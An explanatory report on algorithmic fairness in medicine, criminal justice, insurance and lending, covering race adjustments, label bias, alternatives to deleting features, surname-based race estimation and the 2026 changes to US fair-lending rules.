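These reasons all applied when doctors reconsidered equations that adjusted test results by race. The widely used 2009 kidney equation raised the estimate of kidney function by about 16% for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had filtered more blood at the same creatinine level. In the United States, a patient can normally start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 before the adjustment would get 21 after it, and could not start accumulating time until the disease got worse.

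Researchers had measured filtration directly, so the label here was fairly good and the sign condition gives little support for deleting race. Studies that Khor and her co-authors cite found that removing the race term shifted errors between the races. Critics objected mainly that race is a crude social category, that the adjustment treated all Black patients alike, and that its errors delayed care. A new version of the equation dropped race in 2021.

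The case for leaving race out is stronger for lung function, because the averages used for comparison may be biased. Doctors judge a patient's result against the average for healthy people of the same age, sex and height, and for years many also used a lower average for Black patients. Suppose the expected volume is 4 litres for a white man and 3.4 for a Black man of the same age and height, and doctors treat anything below 80% of the expected volume as a sign of disease. If both men's results are 3 litres, the white man is at 75% of his expected volume and the Black man is at 88%, so only the white man gets further tests. If pollution or poverty lowered the Black average, doctors who use it will mistake the damage for normal lung function.

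*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that many medical societies have acted to remove race from their algorithms. In 2023 a panel of the American Thoracic Society decided against considering race or ethnicity in lung function tests, partly because doctors were failing to diagnose lung disease in Black patients. A single standard has drawbacks too, since a diagnosis can disqualify someone from a physically demanding job or make a surgeon less willing to operate.

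Leaving race out of a medical score does not by itself make the score fair. An academic organisation quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* cited studies of the SOFA score, which measures organ failure without using race. The score mispredicted deaths in a way likely to divert resources from Black patients.

### Can a ban on an input ever be the best policy?

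Liang and colleagues study exclusion in a setting without label bias. A regulator decides which inputs a hospital or lender may use, and the hospital or lender then builds the most accurate model it can. The regulator wants a low error rate for each group and a small gap between the two rates.

In one of their examples, half of each group has some condition. A hospital's test for it is never wrong for the first group and wrong 40% of the time for the second. Without the test, the hospital can only guess, and it is wrong half the time for both groups. A regulator who cared only about the gap in error rates would ban the test, even though the ban makes both groups worse off. If the regulator could treat the groups differently, it could instead add random errors to the first group's results until both groups had an error rate of 40%, which is better for both than a ban.

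The general result depends on whether the inputs are *group-skewed*, meaning that one group has the lower error rate under both the model that suits it best and the model that suits the other group best. If they are not, raising both groups' errors to shrink the gap never makes sense, and banning group membership as an input is a mistake for any regulator who values accuracy and fairness in this sense, however they balance the two. If the inputs are skewed, a ban can be the best choice for some regulators. If the hospital may use group membership, banning any other input is a mistake as long as that input would change some decisions in each group.

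Liang and colleagues used the records from Obermeyer and colleagues' audit to predict which patients would have more than six chronic conditions. The model that was most accurate for Black patients misclassified 4.2% of them and 1.9% of white patients. The model that was most accurate for white patients misclassified 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of white patients. The records are group-skewed because Black patients have the higher error rate under both models, and a regulator could close the gap only by accepting more errors for both races.

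People disagree about whether that is worthwhile, which is a moral question. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of participants chose a more equal division of money even when it left everyone with less. They also note that advocates of race-aware medical algorithms tend to care about total accuracy, while advocates of race-blind ones tend to care about equality. In the two health datasets they examined, regulators who valued only one of these aims gained little from separate models for each group, and those who gained most valued both.

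*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) provides a statistical test of whether excluding an input entirely is the best choice in a particular dataset. Like the theory, the test requires data on the outcome that matters. If the label is a biased measure of that outcome, the test could lead to the wrong exclusion.

### What to find out before deleting a feature

The sign condition is hard to check because developers can calculate from their records how a feature relates to the label, but usually have to assume how it relates to the true outcome. Intuition about the whole population can also mislead them, because the condition concerns these relationships among people who are alike on the other features.

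Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel's preprint (2023) uses a simulated population to explain its theorem. Under its equations and chosen settings, heavy policing and future offending can be negatively correlated among people with the same past arrests even when their correlation in the whole population is as high as about 0.09. Leaving neighbourhood out improves predictions of offending until the overall correlation reaches about 0.38. An analyst who believed the overall correlation was 0.2 would leave neighbourhood out, and one who believed it was 0.5 would keep it, but they could not tell from arrest records alone who was right.

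Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for everyone if possible and for a sample if not. If neither is possible, a developer can simulate the outcome under a range of assumptions, as the researchers did with the felony arrests, and see whether the decision changes. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that data suppliers document who chose each label, how it was produced and whether it stands in for something else.

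A developer should therefore investigate the label before the feature, especially whether the feature affects the chance that the label is wrong.

| What the developer knows about the label | What to do with the feature |
|---|---|
| A better label is available | Change the label, then reconsider the feature |
| The label records the true outcome, or its errors are random | Keep the feature, unless a moral or legal objection justifies the loss of accuracy |
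| Its errors vary with the feature, which otherwise says little about the true outcome | Delete the feature |
| Its errors vary with the feature, which also says a lot about the true outcome | Keep the feature, but correct its weight using a sample |
| Nobody knows how the errors arise | Measure the true outcome for a sample before deciding |

A sample with better data on offending can help show whether to delete a feature even if it is too small to train a new model. Suppose a model of arrests adds 6 points of risk for living in a certain area. If the sample suggests that the right figure is 2 points, deleting the feature is better than keeping it, but if the right figure is 4 points, deleting it makes the predictions worse.

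## What can be done instead of deleting features?

Deleting a feature sets its weight to zero, but the right weight may lie between zero and the weight the model learned. A developer can instead correct the weight, alter the feature, choose a different model, use race explicitly or collect better data. Only some of these methods require the lender to know each applicant's race.

### Averaging race out

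When a lender leaves race out while fitting a model, the model picks up the effect of race through proxies. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a method that removes these proxy effects and loses less accuracy than banning the contentious features. The lender includes race when fitting the model, then neutralizes its effect afterwards.

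For a linear model, this takes two steps. The lender fits the earlier equation, y = a + bx + cr, to its records, so the feature x gets the weight b and not b + cd. It then scores every applicant, Black or white, with

a + bx + cR

where R is the share of Black people among all applicants. Two applicants with the same x get the same score, and nobody's own race enters the calculation.

In the first two-district example, a is 10%, b is zero, c is 10 points and R is 0.5, so every applicant scores 15%. District again has zero weight, as it did when race was in the model. At the 16% cut-off, the lender approves all 200 applicants and expects 30 defaults. With the race-blind model, it approved 100 and could expect 12.

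The new scores are not calibrated by race. Among applicants who score 15%, 20% of Black borrowers and 10% of white borrowers are recorded as defaulting. Whether this is a fault depends on the source of the difference. If Black borrowers did default twice as often, the lender is accepting a risk above its cut-off on their loans and relying on white borrowers to cover the losses. But if the lender's staff failed to record half of the white borrowers' defaults, the true rate is 20% for both groups, and giving everyone the same score makes sense, although 15% is too low.

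Averaging removes only proxy absorption. In the late-payment example, it narrows the gap in average scores from 2.2 points to 2. The remaining gap exists because Black applicants paid late more often.

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, extend the idea to other kinds of model with a procedure they call "train then mask". The developer trains the most accurate model possible with race included, sets race to the same value for everyone, and then adds a constant to the predictions, chosen to make decisions as accurate as possible on a separate set of records. In a linear model, this ranks people in the same order as averaging does.

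Ghili and colleagues also offer a test for hidden discrimination. They treat the model that includes race as giving the correct ranking of people within each race, and a model discriminates latently if it changes that ranking. In the two-district example, the model with race scores all Black applicants at 20%, while the race-blind model scores those in South at 18% and those in North at 12%. The race-blind model fails the test because it ranks Black applicants in South above those in North, although they are tied when race is included.

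The guarantee depends on *separability*, which requires the other features to combine into a single number in the same way for both races. Race can then shift a score but cannot change the features' relative weights. Ordinary logistic regression satisfies this condition. A cancer model violates it if family history is less informative for Black patients. Setting everyone's race to "white" in such a model would apply a weight learned from white patients to Black patients' family histories.

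Insurers can use the *discrimination-free premium*, which Lindholm and co-authors introduced in 2022, according to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025). The insurer estimates what a customer would cost as a member of each group, then averages the estimates with the same weights for every customer. Suppose drivers with a certain record cost $900 a year if they are men and $600 if they are women, and 80% of the drivers with that record are men. An insurer whose model ignores sex charges them all $840, because the record partly stands in for being male. If half of all the insurer's customers are women, the discrimination-free premium weights the two estimates equally and comes to $750. The insurer then loses money on these drivers and may have to raise other prices.

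Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, tested averaging on 264,379 New York City bail cases of Black and white men arrested between November 2008 and November 2013 and released before trial. The label was whether the defendant later missed a court date. Every feature they examined was correlated with race, including age, type of charge and number of past convictions, so deleting all the correlates would have left nothing to predict with. They also tried a model fitted only to white defendants and applied to everyone. The table shows what would happen if judges released the half of defendants with the lowest scores.

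| Model | Black share of released defendants | Released defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race deleted | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Race averaged out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Fitted to white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Yang and Dobbie estimate that, across the city over those five years, averaging would have freed about 3,500 more Black defendants than deletion and led to 76 more missed court dates. Because the number of releases is fixed, about 3,500 fewer white defendants would have been released.

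Simply deleting race raised the Black share by 5.9 points, and averaging raised it by another 0.9. The proxies had picked up little of race's effect. Being Black added 3.5 points to the risk of missing court, but deleting race changed most of the other weights only slightly. For example, a drink-driving charge lowered the risk by 6.4 points with race in the model and by 7.2 points without it. The benefit of averaging shrinks as judges release more people, to 0.4 points when they release 70% and almost nothing at 90%.

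The model fitted to white defendants gave less predictable results. At a 70% release rate, it would have freed a slightly smaller share of Black defendants than deletion. When Yang and Dobbie changed the label to rearrest and set the release rate at 50%, it would have freed 7,600 more Black defendants than deletion, and averaging would have freed 3,300 more. All these figures come from simulations on defendants whom judges had released, so they may not hold for the roughly 15% who stayed in jail.

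### Adjusting a proxy

A developer who objects to what a feature reveals can change its values instead of deleting it. Sharma gives the example of the length of an applicant's credit history, which helps predict default but also reveals age. If the lender records every history longer than, say, 20 years as 20, it can still tell new borrowers from experienced ones but can no longer pick out the oldest applicants.

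Sharma's method learns such changes automatically. A second model, the *adjuster*, looks at a person's other features, z, and calculates a correction g(z). The lender's model then receives

x′ = x + g(z)

in place of the original feature x. The developer trains the adjuster to make two quantities small. One is the protected group's highest share in any part of the feature's range, the same quantity that Sharma's proxy test examines. The other is the average size of the corrections, which preserves what x says about the label. A setting chosen by the developer determines how much the second counts. Training requires data on race, but the finished adjuster does not.

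Sharma tried this on 2018 census records from California, with a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Education was a proxy for the census category "some other race alone", which covered 11.7% of people but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma. The table uses the ranking measure of accuracy from earlier sections and one of the two types of adjuster that Sharma tested.

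| Version of the education feature | Group's highest share in any part of the range | Accuracy gained over deleting education |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 1.02 points |
| Light adjustment | 24.0% | 0.91 points |
| Medium adjustment | 16.1% | 0.79 points |
| Heavy adjustment | 14.0% | 0.52 points |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.11 points |

Adjusting the education feature kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost. Adding random noise was much worse because it blurs everyone's education data, while the adjuster makes larger changes where they hide more about race.

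This is a modest gain on one public dataset. A more basic problem is that the lender's model receives both the adjusted feature and the other features used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could in principle work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. The adjustment therefore limits what education reveals by itself, but not what the whole model can infer. Sharma's tables report accuracy and proxy strength, but not whether the gap between groups in the final decisions shrank.

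Sharma suggests a similar step for language models. A classifier would estimate whether a text reveals the writer's group, and a second program would rewrite the text, for instance into a standard dialect, before passing it to the language model. Rewriting could also remove information needed for the decision.

### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

Developers usually have more than one good model to choose from. Training typically involves chance, such as which records the developer sets aside for testing, so two runs can produce equally accurate models that make different mistakes. Suppose two such models each wrongly refuse 50 safe applicants out of 1,000. If the first refuses 40 Black and 10 white applicants, and the second refuses 25 of each, the lender can reduce the disparity without losing accuracy by choosing the second, which is called a *less discriminatory algorithm*.

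*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models vary when a developer repeats the training. The researchers used three public datasets, including US mortgage applications, and three common types of model. For each combination, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models on each sample. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. The researchers measured both on the full dataset from which they had drawn each sample, so the differences are not just due to chance in a small test set. But a lender would gain less than the full 20%, because its starting model would probably lie between the two extremes.

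Most of the benefit came from the first 60 or so models, after which each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average. In several cases, the gains were tiny after fewer than 10. Computing cost roughly $0.00004 per model.

Hays and colleagues also provide a rule for when to stop searching. After each model, the developer calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will beat the best so far, and multiplies it by the most that the gap could still shrink. Suppose the best model has a gap of 8 points and the chance of beating it is at most 1%. Then one more model will reduce the gap by at most 0.08 points on average. If a model costs $100 to train and the lender values a one-point reduction at $1,000, another model is worth training only if the expected reduction is above 0.1 points, so the lender can stop. The rule is cautious and typically led to training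 tens of models more than necessary. It could help a lender show a court that its search was long enough.

Real lenders may find less variation among repeated models because, as Hays and colleagues note, a typical credit model uses hundreds of thousands or millions of records, and more data tends to make the models more alike. Training each model on a larger dataset also costs more.

A search can also find improvements that do not exist. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and its test sample is so small that each measurement is typically off by 2 points. The model that looks best will seem to have a gap of about 5 points, but its gap among new applicants will still be about 10. To check the result, the lender therefore needs records that it has not used to train or choose the model.

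Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that, if no two applicants are identical, some rule is perfectly accurate on one set of records and has no disparity on another. The rule approves only those in the first set who repaid, and everyone in the second. It would be useless for new applicants, so good results on existing data cannot by themselves prove that a better model is available. This is a particular problem in lawsuits, where neither side may have unseen records to test a model on. Laufer and colleagues suggest that courts should ask whether an alternative is likely to work on future applicants, and that simpler models generally deserve more trust.

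They also prove that finding a model with a smaller disparity at a given level of performance is computationally intractable in general, but argue that this is unlikely to matter in practice. When they generated alternative models at random, some reduced the disparity on new data, sometimes without reducing performance.

A lender can search directly for a less discriminatory model instead of relying on chance variation. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) look for the model with the smallest disparity among those whose error rates stay within fixed limits. On consumer-finance data, they found that models used in common ways could discriminate unnecessarily. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends comparing different model families as well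 as versions of the same model.

Whether a lender can find a fairer alternative model depends on how much accuracy it will give up. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some institutions accept alternatives whose accuracy is within one or two percentage points of the original model's. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an alternative must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. It provides a statistical test of whether any such alternative exists, accounting for the uncertainty in a limited sample.

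Searching over whole models seems more promising than removing suspicious features one by one. FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results* describes tests of software that helps lenders trace a disparity to particular features. Dropping the features it identified did not produce less discriminatory models.

Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) warn that a lender may narrow the gap in approvals between groups by making noisier, less accurate decisions about its most vulnerable borrowers. Similarly, in the Broward County example, equal error rates required almost random scores for Black defendants. Their lender simulation suggests that regulators can weigh the approval gap and the accuracy gap together.

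### Using race in the decision

Putting race in the score is the simplest way to restore calibration. It can widen the gap in decisions, as in the first two-district example, or direct more care to people at higher risk, as in breast cancer screening.

A lender can instead use a different cut-off for each race. In the example where debt determined the risk of default, the lender approved everyone with low debt, which was 55% of Black applicants and 70% of white ones. To approve 70% of both groups, it would have to lend to 15 of the 45 Black applicants with high debt, who default 25% of the time. Those loans would lose $130 each on average, so the lender's profit would fall from $8,750 to $6,800. About four of the 15 borrowers would default, which would harm them too.

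Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that a single cut-off is best if the only aim is to prevent crime with as few detentions as possible, but that the best rule satisfying any one of several popular definitions of fairness uses separate cut-offs. In 2017 they compared the estimated safety of the best single cut-off with that of the best rule under each definition, using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County and assuming that judges would detain 30% of them.

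| Fairness requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates for both races | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

Here "low risk" means that the single cut-off would have released the person. For every 1,000 defendants, equal detention rates would mean jailing about 51 low-risk people and releasing 51 riskier ones. The single cut-off also has a drawback, because it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones.

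The main objection to separate cut-offs is that people with equal risk should receive equal treatment. If a court detains white defendants above a 10% risk and Black defendants above 20%, it will detain a white defendant with a 15% risk and release a Black defendant with the same risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues regard a single standard for everyone as an important kind of equality in its own right.

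This objection depends on the scores measuring risk equally well for both races. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white one for the same conduct, a 20% score may represent a lower true risk for a Black defendant, and a higher cut-off for Black defendants could bring the two groups closer to equal treatment. The estimated increase in violent crime would then be too high. The calculation also treats detention as equally harmful to everyone and leaves out long-term effects on families and neighbourhoods. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that courts have other options, such as supervising people outside jail or providing services that help them avoid reoffending.

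A lender can also vary its cut-off by place. In a 2022 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Meursault and co-authors studied separate cut-offs for lower-income neighbourhoods and other areas. These narrowed the gap between the two kinds of area, but the lender also classed more people who later defaulted as good risks. The trade-off improved when the lender also adopted a more sophisticated model.

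Separate cut-offs by race are difficult to apply when the lender does not know an applicant's race. If the lender guessed race from district in the two-district example, the 20 white applicants in South would get the cut-off meant for Black applicants, and the 20 Black applicants in North would not. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, report that corrections based on a guessed group generally fail to equalize scores. Their method adjusts each score according to the probability that the person belongs to each group. It needs data with recorded race to learn how to estimate these probabilities, but at the time of the decision it infers them from the applicant's other features.

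### Collecting better information

The methods so far use only features the lender already has, but the lender can also collect new ones. In the first two-district example, neither race nor district caused default. Suppose the cause was a lack of savings, and that 5% of borrowers with savings default, compared with 25% of those who have none, whatever their race. If 25% of Black borrowers and 75% of white borrowers have savings, their default rates are 20% and 10%, as in the lender's records. The lender can now ask applicants about savings and use the same 16% cut-off.

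| Method | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Loans | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include race | 0% | 100% | 100 | 10 |
| Delete race | 20% | 80% | 100 | 12 |
| Average race out | 100% | 100% | 200 | 30 |
| Add savings | 25% | 75% | 100 | 5 |

With savings in the model, the scores are calibrated for both races and the lender has the fewest defaults per loan. It approves the 25 Black applicants who are safe borrowers, wherever they live, and race no longer helps to predict default. But the gap in approvals is still 50 points, because better measurement cannot remove the real 50-point gap in savings.

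Where coarsening caused the disparity, the improvement can be much larger. In the second two-district example, adding debt to a model that had only district cut the gap from 60 points to 15 and raised the lender's profit from $2,000 to $8,750. The extra $6,750 is about $34 for each of the 200 applicants, so the lender would profit if checking an applicant's debts cost less than that. If the check cost more, a lender that cares only about profit would keep using the neighbourhood average, even though the safe applicants in South would benefit most from the check.

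Adding information helps most when the new information is accurate for the group that the existing features describe poorly, as credit reports were for Black job-seekers in Bartik and Nelson's study. It can do harm if the label is biased, because a new feature may help the model predict the bias. It can also hurt applicants who are paid in cash or have no bank account, since they may be unable to document their savings and the lender may treat the missing document as a bad sign.

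### Which methods need race data?

| Method | Race data to build the model | Race data for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average race out | Yes | No |
| Adjust a proxy | Yes | No |
| Search for a less discriminatory algorithm | Yes, to measure the disparity | No |
| Include race in the score | Yes | Yes |
| Separate cut-offs by race | Yes | Yes |
| Separate cut-offs by neighbourhood | No | No |
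| Collect better information | No | No |

A lender would still need race data to find out whether either of the last two methods had narrowed a racial gap.

Many lenders do not record race and have to estimate it from names and addresses, which weakens the methods that use race to build the model. If the lender in the two-district example estimated race from district alone, everyone in South would have the same estimate. The fitting procedure could not separate the effect of race from that of district, so there would be no separate race effect to average out. Surnames help only to the extent that they distinguish between neighbours of different races.

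Estimates of race also make proxies look weaker than they are. Suppose everyone who gives a certain answer on an application form is Black, but the lender's estimates give each of them a 70% chance of being Black. The answer will then seem to reveal much less about race than it does. Sharma recommends lowering the proxy test's threshold to allow for this.

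## What do lenders do, and what does US law require of them?

Several of the alternatives to deletion require data on applicants' race, at least while the lender builds or tests its model. Many lenders keep those data away from their model builders, mostly for legal reasons. Two federal statutes forbid racial discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other loans on a home, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all credit, including car loans, credit cards and business loans. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the 1974 act. In 2026 it removed disparate impact from those rules, and two lawsuits are challenging the change.

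### Why lenders delete features

A lender that gives its model race as an input risks a claim of disparate treatment, even if race would make the scores more accurate. Deleting race removes the most obvious evidence for such a claim. Deleting features that look like stand-ins for race helps the lender deny that it chose inputs for that purpose. A lender can do both without checking its approvals for racial disparities.

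Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B described a three-step test for disparate impact, which the National Consumer Law Center reproduces in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A neutral practice could be unlawful if it disadvantaged one group more than others. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need. The defence failed if the lender could reasonably have met that need equally well by less disparate means.

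The lender that scores applicants by district and ignores their debts never uses race, so a disparate-treatment claim would need evidence that it chose district to exclude Black applicants. A disparate-impact claim would start with its approval rates of 20% for Black applicants and 80% for white ones. The lender could reply that district predicts default, but this defence would fail because adding debt would narrow the gap and raise the lender's profit. With debt in the model, Black applicants' approval rate is still 79% of white applicants', just under the 80% guideline. But the lender would then have a much better defence, because the remaining gap comes from a fact about each applicant that predicts default.

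A lender has to know or estimate its applicants' race to run this test on its own model, but it has to keep race out of its decisions to avoid disparate treatment. Lenders have usually dealt with this conflict by assigning the testing and the decisions to different people.

### What practitioners described

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders test for discrimination. Every participant who worked for a lender subject to these laws described a team dedicated to this testing, but methods varied widely. The interviews predate the CFPB's 2026 rule and did not include small lenders or state regulators. Participants may have described their own firms too favourably.

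Reviewers usually began by checking whether any feature was a protected characteristic, whether each had an intuitive connection with creditworthiness, and whether any correlated strongly with race. A former regulator described lists that marked features red if they could not go into a model, yellow if they needed further analysis, and green if they had a clear and defensible link to credit.

Such a review can catch a crude proxy, but it can miss many weak clues that together reveal race and can flag useful features such as debt or income.

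For the models that approved or priced loans, lenders also compared results between groups, for instance by dividing one group's approval rate by another's. A lawyer described a different check, in which one institution compared the default rates its model predicted for Black and white borrowers with their past default rates, and considered the model low risk if the predicted gap was no wider than the past one. The model based on district alone would pass this check, because its average prediction for each race is right, but it would refuse the 40 Black applicants in South who have low debt.

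Many lenders gave race data only to the compliance staff who tested the finished model. The people who built the model could not see the data and sometimes could not see the test results. According to one engineer, after a bad result "they would just be told to change the model", without knowing what to change. Some participants found this so frustrating that they left their jobs.

A few firms had begun to relax the separation. One let its model builders use an automatic tool that estimated the disparity without showing anyone's race. It limited how often they could run the tool, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could work out much of the hidden information from changes in the estimate. Many lenders also assumed that using race data while building a model, even to reduce a disparity, would count as disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading of the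 law, but note that it kept lenders from trying many of the methods researchers have proposed.

Business managers decided whether to adopt a fairer model, and they often refused to give up any accuracy for it. One outside specialist thought this inconsistent, saying that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it but won't accept a loss of that size to narrow a disparity. Some firms wrote memos justifying the disparity to regulators and did little to look for alternatives. Another firm often didn't test its models if they used only ordinary credit data.

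Government examinations motivated this work more than private lawsuits did. The CFPB and other financial regulators can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint, while the agency that enforces employment discrimination law mostly responds to complaints. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

### What drop-one analysis can and cannot find

Most participants said their main method for reducing a disparity was *drop-one analysis*. The lender removes one feature, retrains the model, and measures its accuracy and the gap between groups. It then puts the feature back and repeats this with the next one. If one of the new models has a smaller gap and is accurate enough, the lender can use it in place of the original. For a model with 50 features, this means training 50 new models. Removing every possible pair of features would require 1,225, and trying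 every combination would require more than a quadrillion.

Drop-one is safer than deleting whatever looks suspicious, because the lender measures the effect of each deletion. In the example with debt and district, the lender would see that dropping debt widens the approval gap, and would keep debt in the model. But at a cut-off of 16%, dropping debt closes the gap, because the lender then approves everyone. The lender would have to check accuracy to see that it was about to approve 75 people with a 25% risk of default.

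Proxy absorption is a harder problem for drop-one analysis. Suppose the lender in the first two-district example, whose records show default rates of 20% for Black borrowers and 10% for white borrowers, has two features, the applicant's district and the nearest branch. Each district has one branch, so the features carry identical information. If the lender drops either feature, the other takes over its 6 points of risk and the gap in approvals stays at 60 points. Neither feature appears to matter, although dropping both would give everyone a score of 15% and close the gap.

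A lender that allowed no loss of accuracy would reject that change anyway, because accuracy on the ranking measure used earlier would fall from 56% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Whether that loss should matter to the lender depends on why the recorded default rates differ. Drop-one cannot show why, because it treats the label as correct.

Drop-one also cannot show that the lender should *add* a feature. If the lender starts with district alone, the only other model it can try is one without district, which refuses everyone at the 12% cut-off. The analysis therefore misses the improvement from asking about debt.

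Most participants believed that complex models need newer methods. One engineer called drop-one "an old school method", and another had found generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other, far more effective. A few firms compared thousands of candidate models, much like the searches for less discriminatory algorithms in the previous section, and accepted a 1% to 2% loss in performance. They used race data only to choose among models they had already trained, and one engineer's legal department was comfortable with that.

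### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Federal law requires mortgage lenders to collect applicants' race, though applicants may decline to give it. For other loans, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking. Black and colleagues point out that lenders have a lawful way to collect race for these loans but rarely use it. One reason may be that a lender that collects it must then test for discrimination.

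Lenders usually estimate race instead, with a method called *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG). The CFPB described it in a 2014 paper, which many firms took as tacit approval. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the estimated probability of belonging to racial group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in area g. The denominator sums over all racial groups so that the probabilities add up to 1.

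Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that 80% of the city's Black residents and 20% of its white residents live in South. For someone with that surname in South, the probability of being Black is (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 73%. For someone with the same surname in North, it is 14%. A lender that assigns each person to the most likely group would label the first person Black and the second white. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false where relatives live near each other.

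The CFPB also used such estimates in a series of cases against car lenders, beginning with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether guesses about race could justify large penalties.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured the errors with car insurance prices in North Carolina, where voter records include self-reported race. They assigned each of about 1.85 million voters the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. They then calculated how much more each group paid than white voters, first using recorded race and then using race guessed by a version of BISG that also uses first names. To isolate the effect of the wrong labels, they also gave everyone the average premium of their true racial group before comparing the guessed groups.

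| Group | Extra premium, recorded race | Extra premium, effect of wrong labels alone | Extra premium, guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Wrong labels shrink every gap because they mix the groups. About 22% of the people whom the method labelled Black were white, and it labelled 32% of Black voters white. The average works out at $2.08 above the true white average for people labelled Black and $0.37 above it for people labelled white, a difference of $1.71. Xin and colleagues prove that such mixing must reduce the variation between groups if mistakes are equally common in both directions. The gaps in their data shrank even though the mistakes were uneven, with 140,072 Black voters labelled white and 82,036 white voters labelled Black.

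With actual premiums, however, the estimated gap between Black and white voters was larger with guessed race than with recorded race. It was still too large after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment ($2.27 with guessed race, $1.74 with recorded race). The method makes more mistakes in places where one race predominates, and those places also tend to have unusual prices.

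The two-district example helps explain why the error can go either way. Suppose an auditor guesses that everyone in South is Black and everyone in North is white. If the lender's race-blind model approves everyone in North and no one in South, the true gap in approvals is 60 points, but the auditor will measure 100. If the lender instead uses race itself, approving every white applicant and no Black applicants, the true gap is 100 points, but the auditor will measure 60. Guessing race from address exaggerates a disparity that comes from address and understates one that comes directly from race.

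The insurance study is an extreme case because its premiums varied only with zip code, age and sex, while loan prices depend on much more. Still, Xin and colleagues cite mortgage studies in which guessed race overstated the gap, and a study of loan approvals in which it understated the gap. A lender that finds no gap with guessed race therefore cannot be sure that there is none, and a small gap may be an artefact.

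### The federal rules since July 2026

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule amending Regulation B (Federal Register document 2026-07804), which took effect on 21 July. The agency received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the change, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test". The new text reads, "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Neutral criteria remain unlawful if they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. The bank in Corbett-Davies and Goel's example, which scores people on zip code alone in order to refuse Black applicants, would still break the law. A lender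 that scored people on zip code alone through carelessness would not break Regulation B, nor would one whose model had moved weight from race to district without anyone intending it.

The word "advantaging" could cause difficulty for lenders that want to narrow a racial gap. If a lender replaces one neutral feature with another because the change helps Black applicants, an opponent might argue that it chose the new feature as a proxy for race. Courts have had little time to consider that argument. It poses little risk to a lender that adds debt to its model because debt predicts default.

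Two other changes are relevant to redlining. Regulation B used to forbid "acts or practices" that would discourage people from applying because of their race. The ban now covers only statements, including images. Under the old wording, regulators could challenge a lender's choice of branches or advertising, the kind of conduct alleged against Decatur Federal. For-profit lenders may also no longer use race, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for a *special purpose credit program*, which serves people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. These programs had been an exception to the ban on using race in lending decisions.

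The Fair Housing Act still covers unintended effects. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs may bring disparate-impact claims under the Act but must identify a policy that causes the disparity, so a statistical gap alone is not enough.

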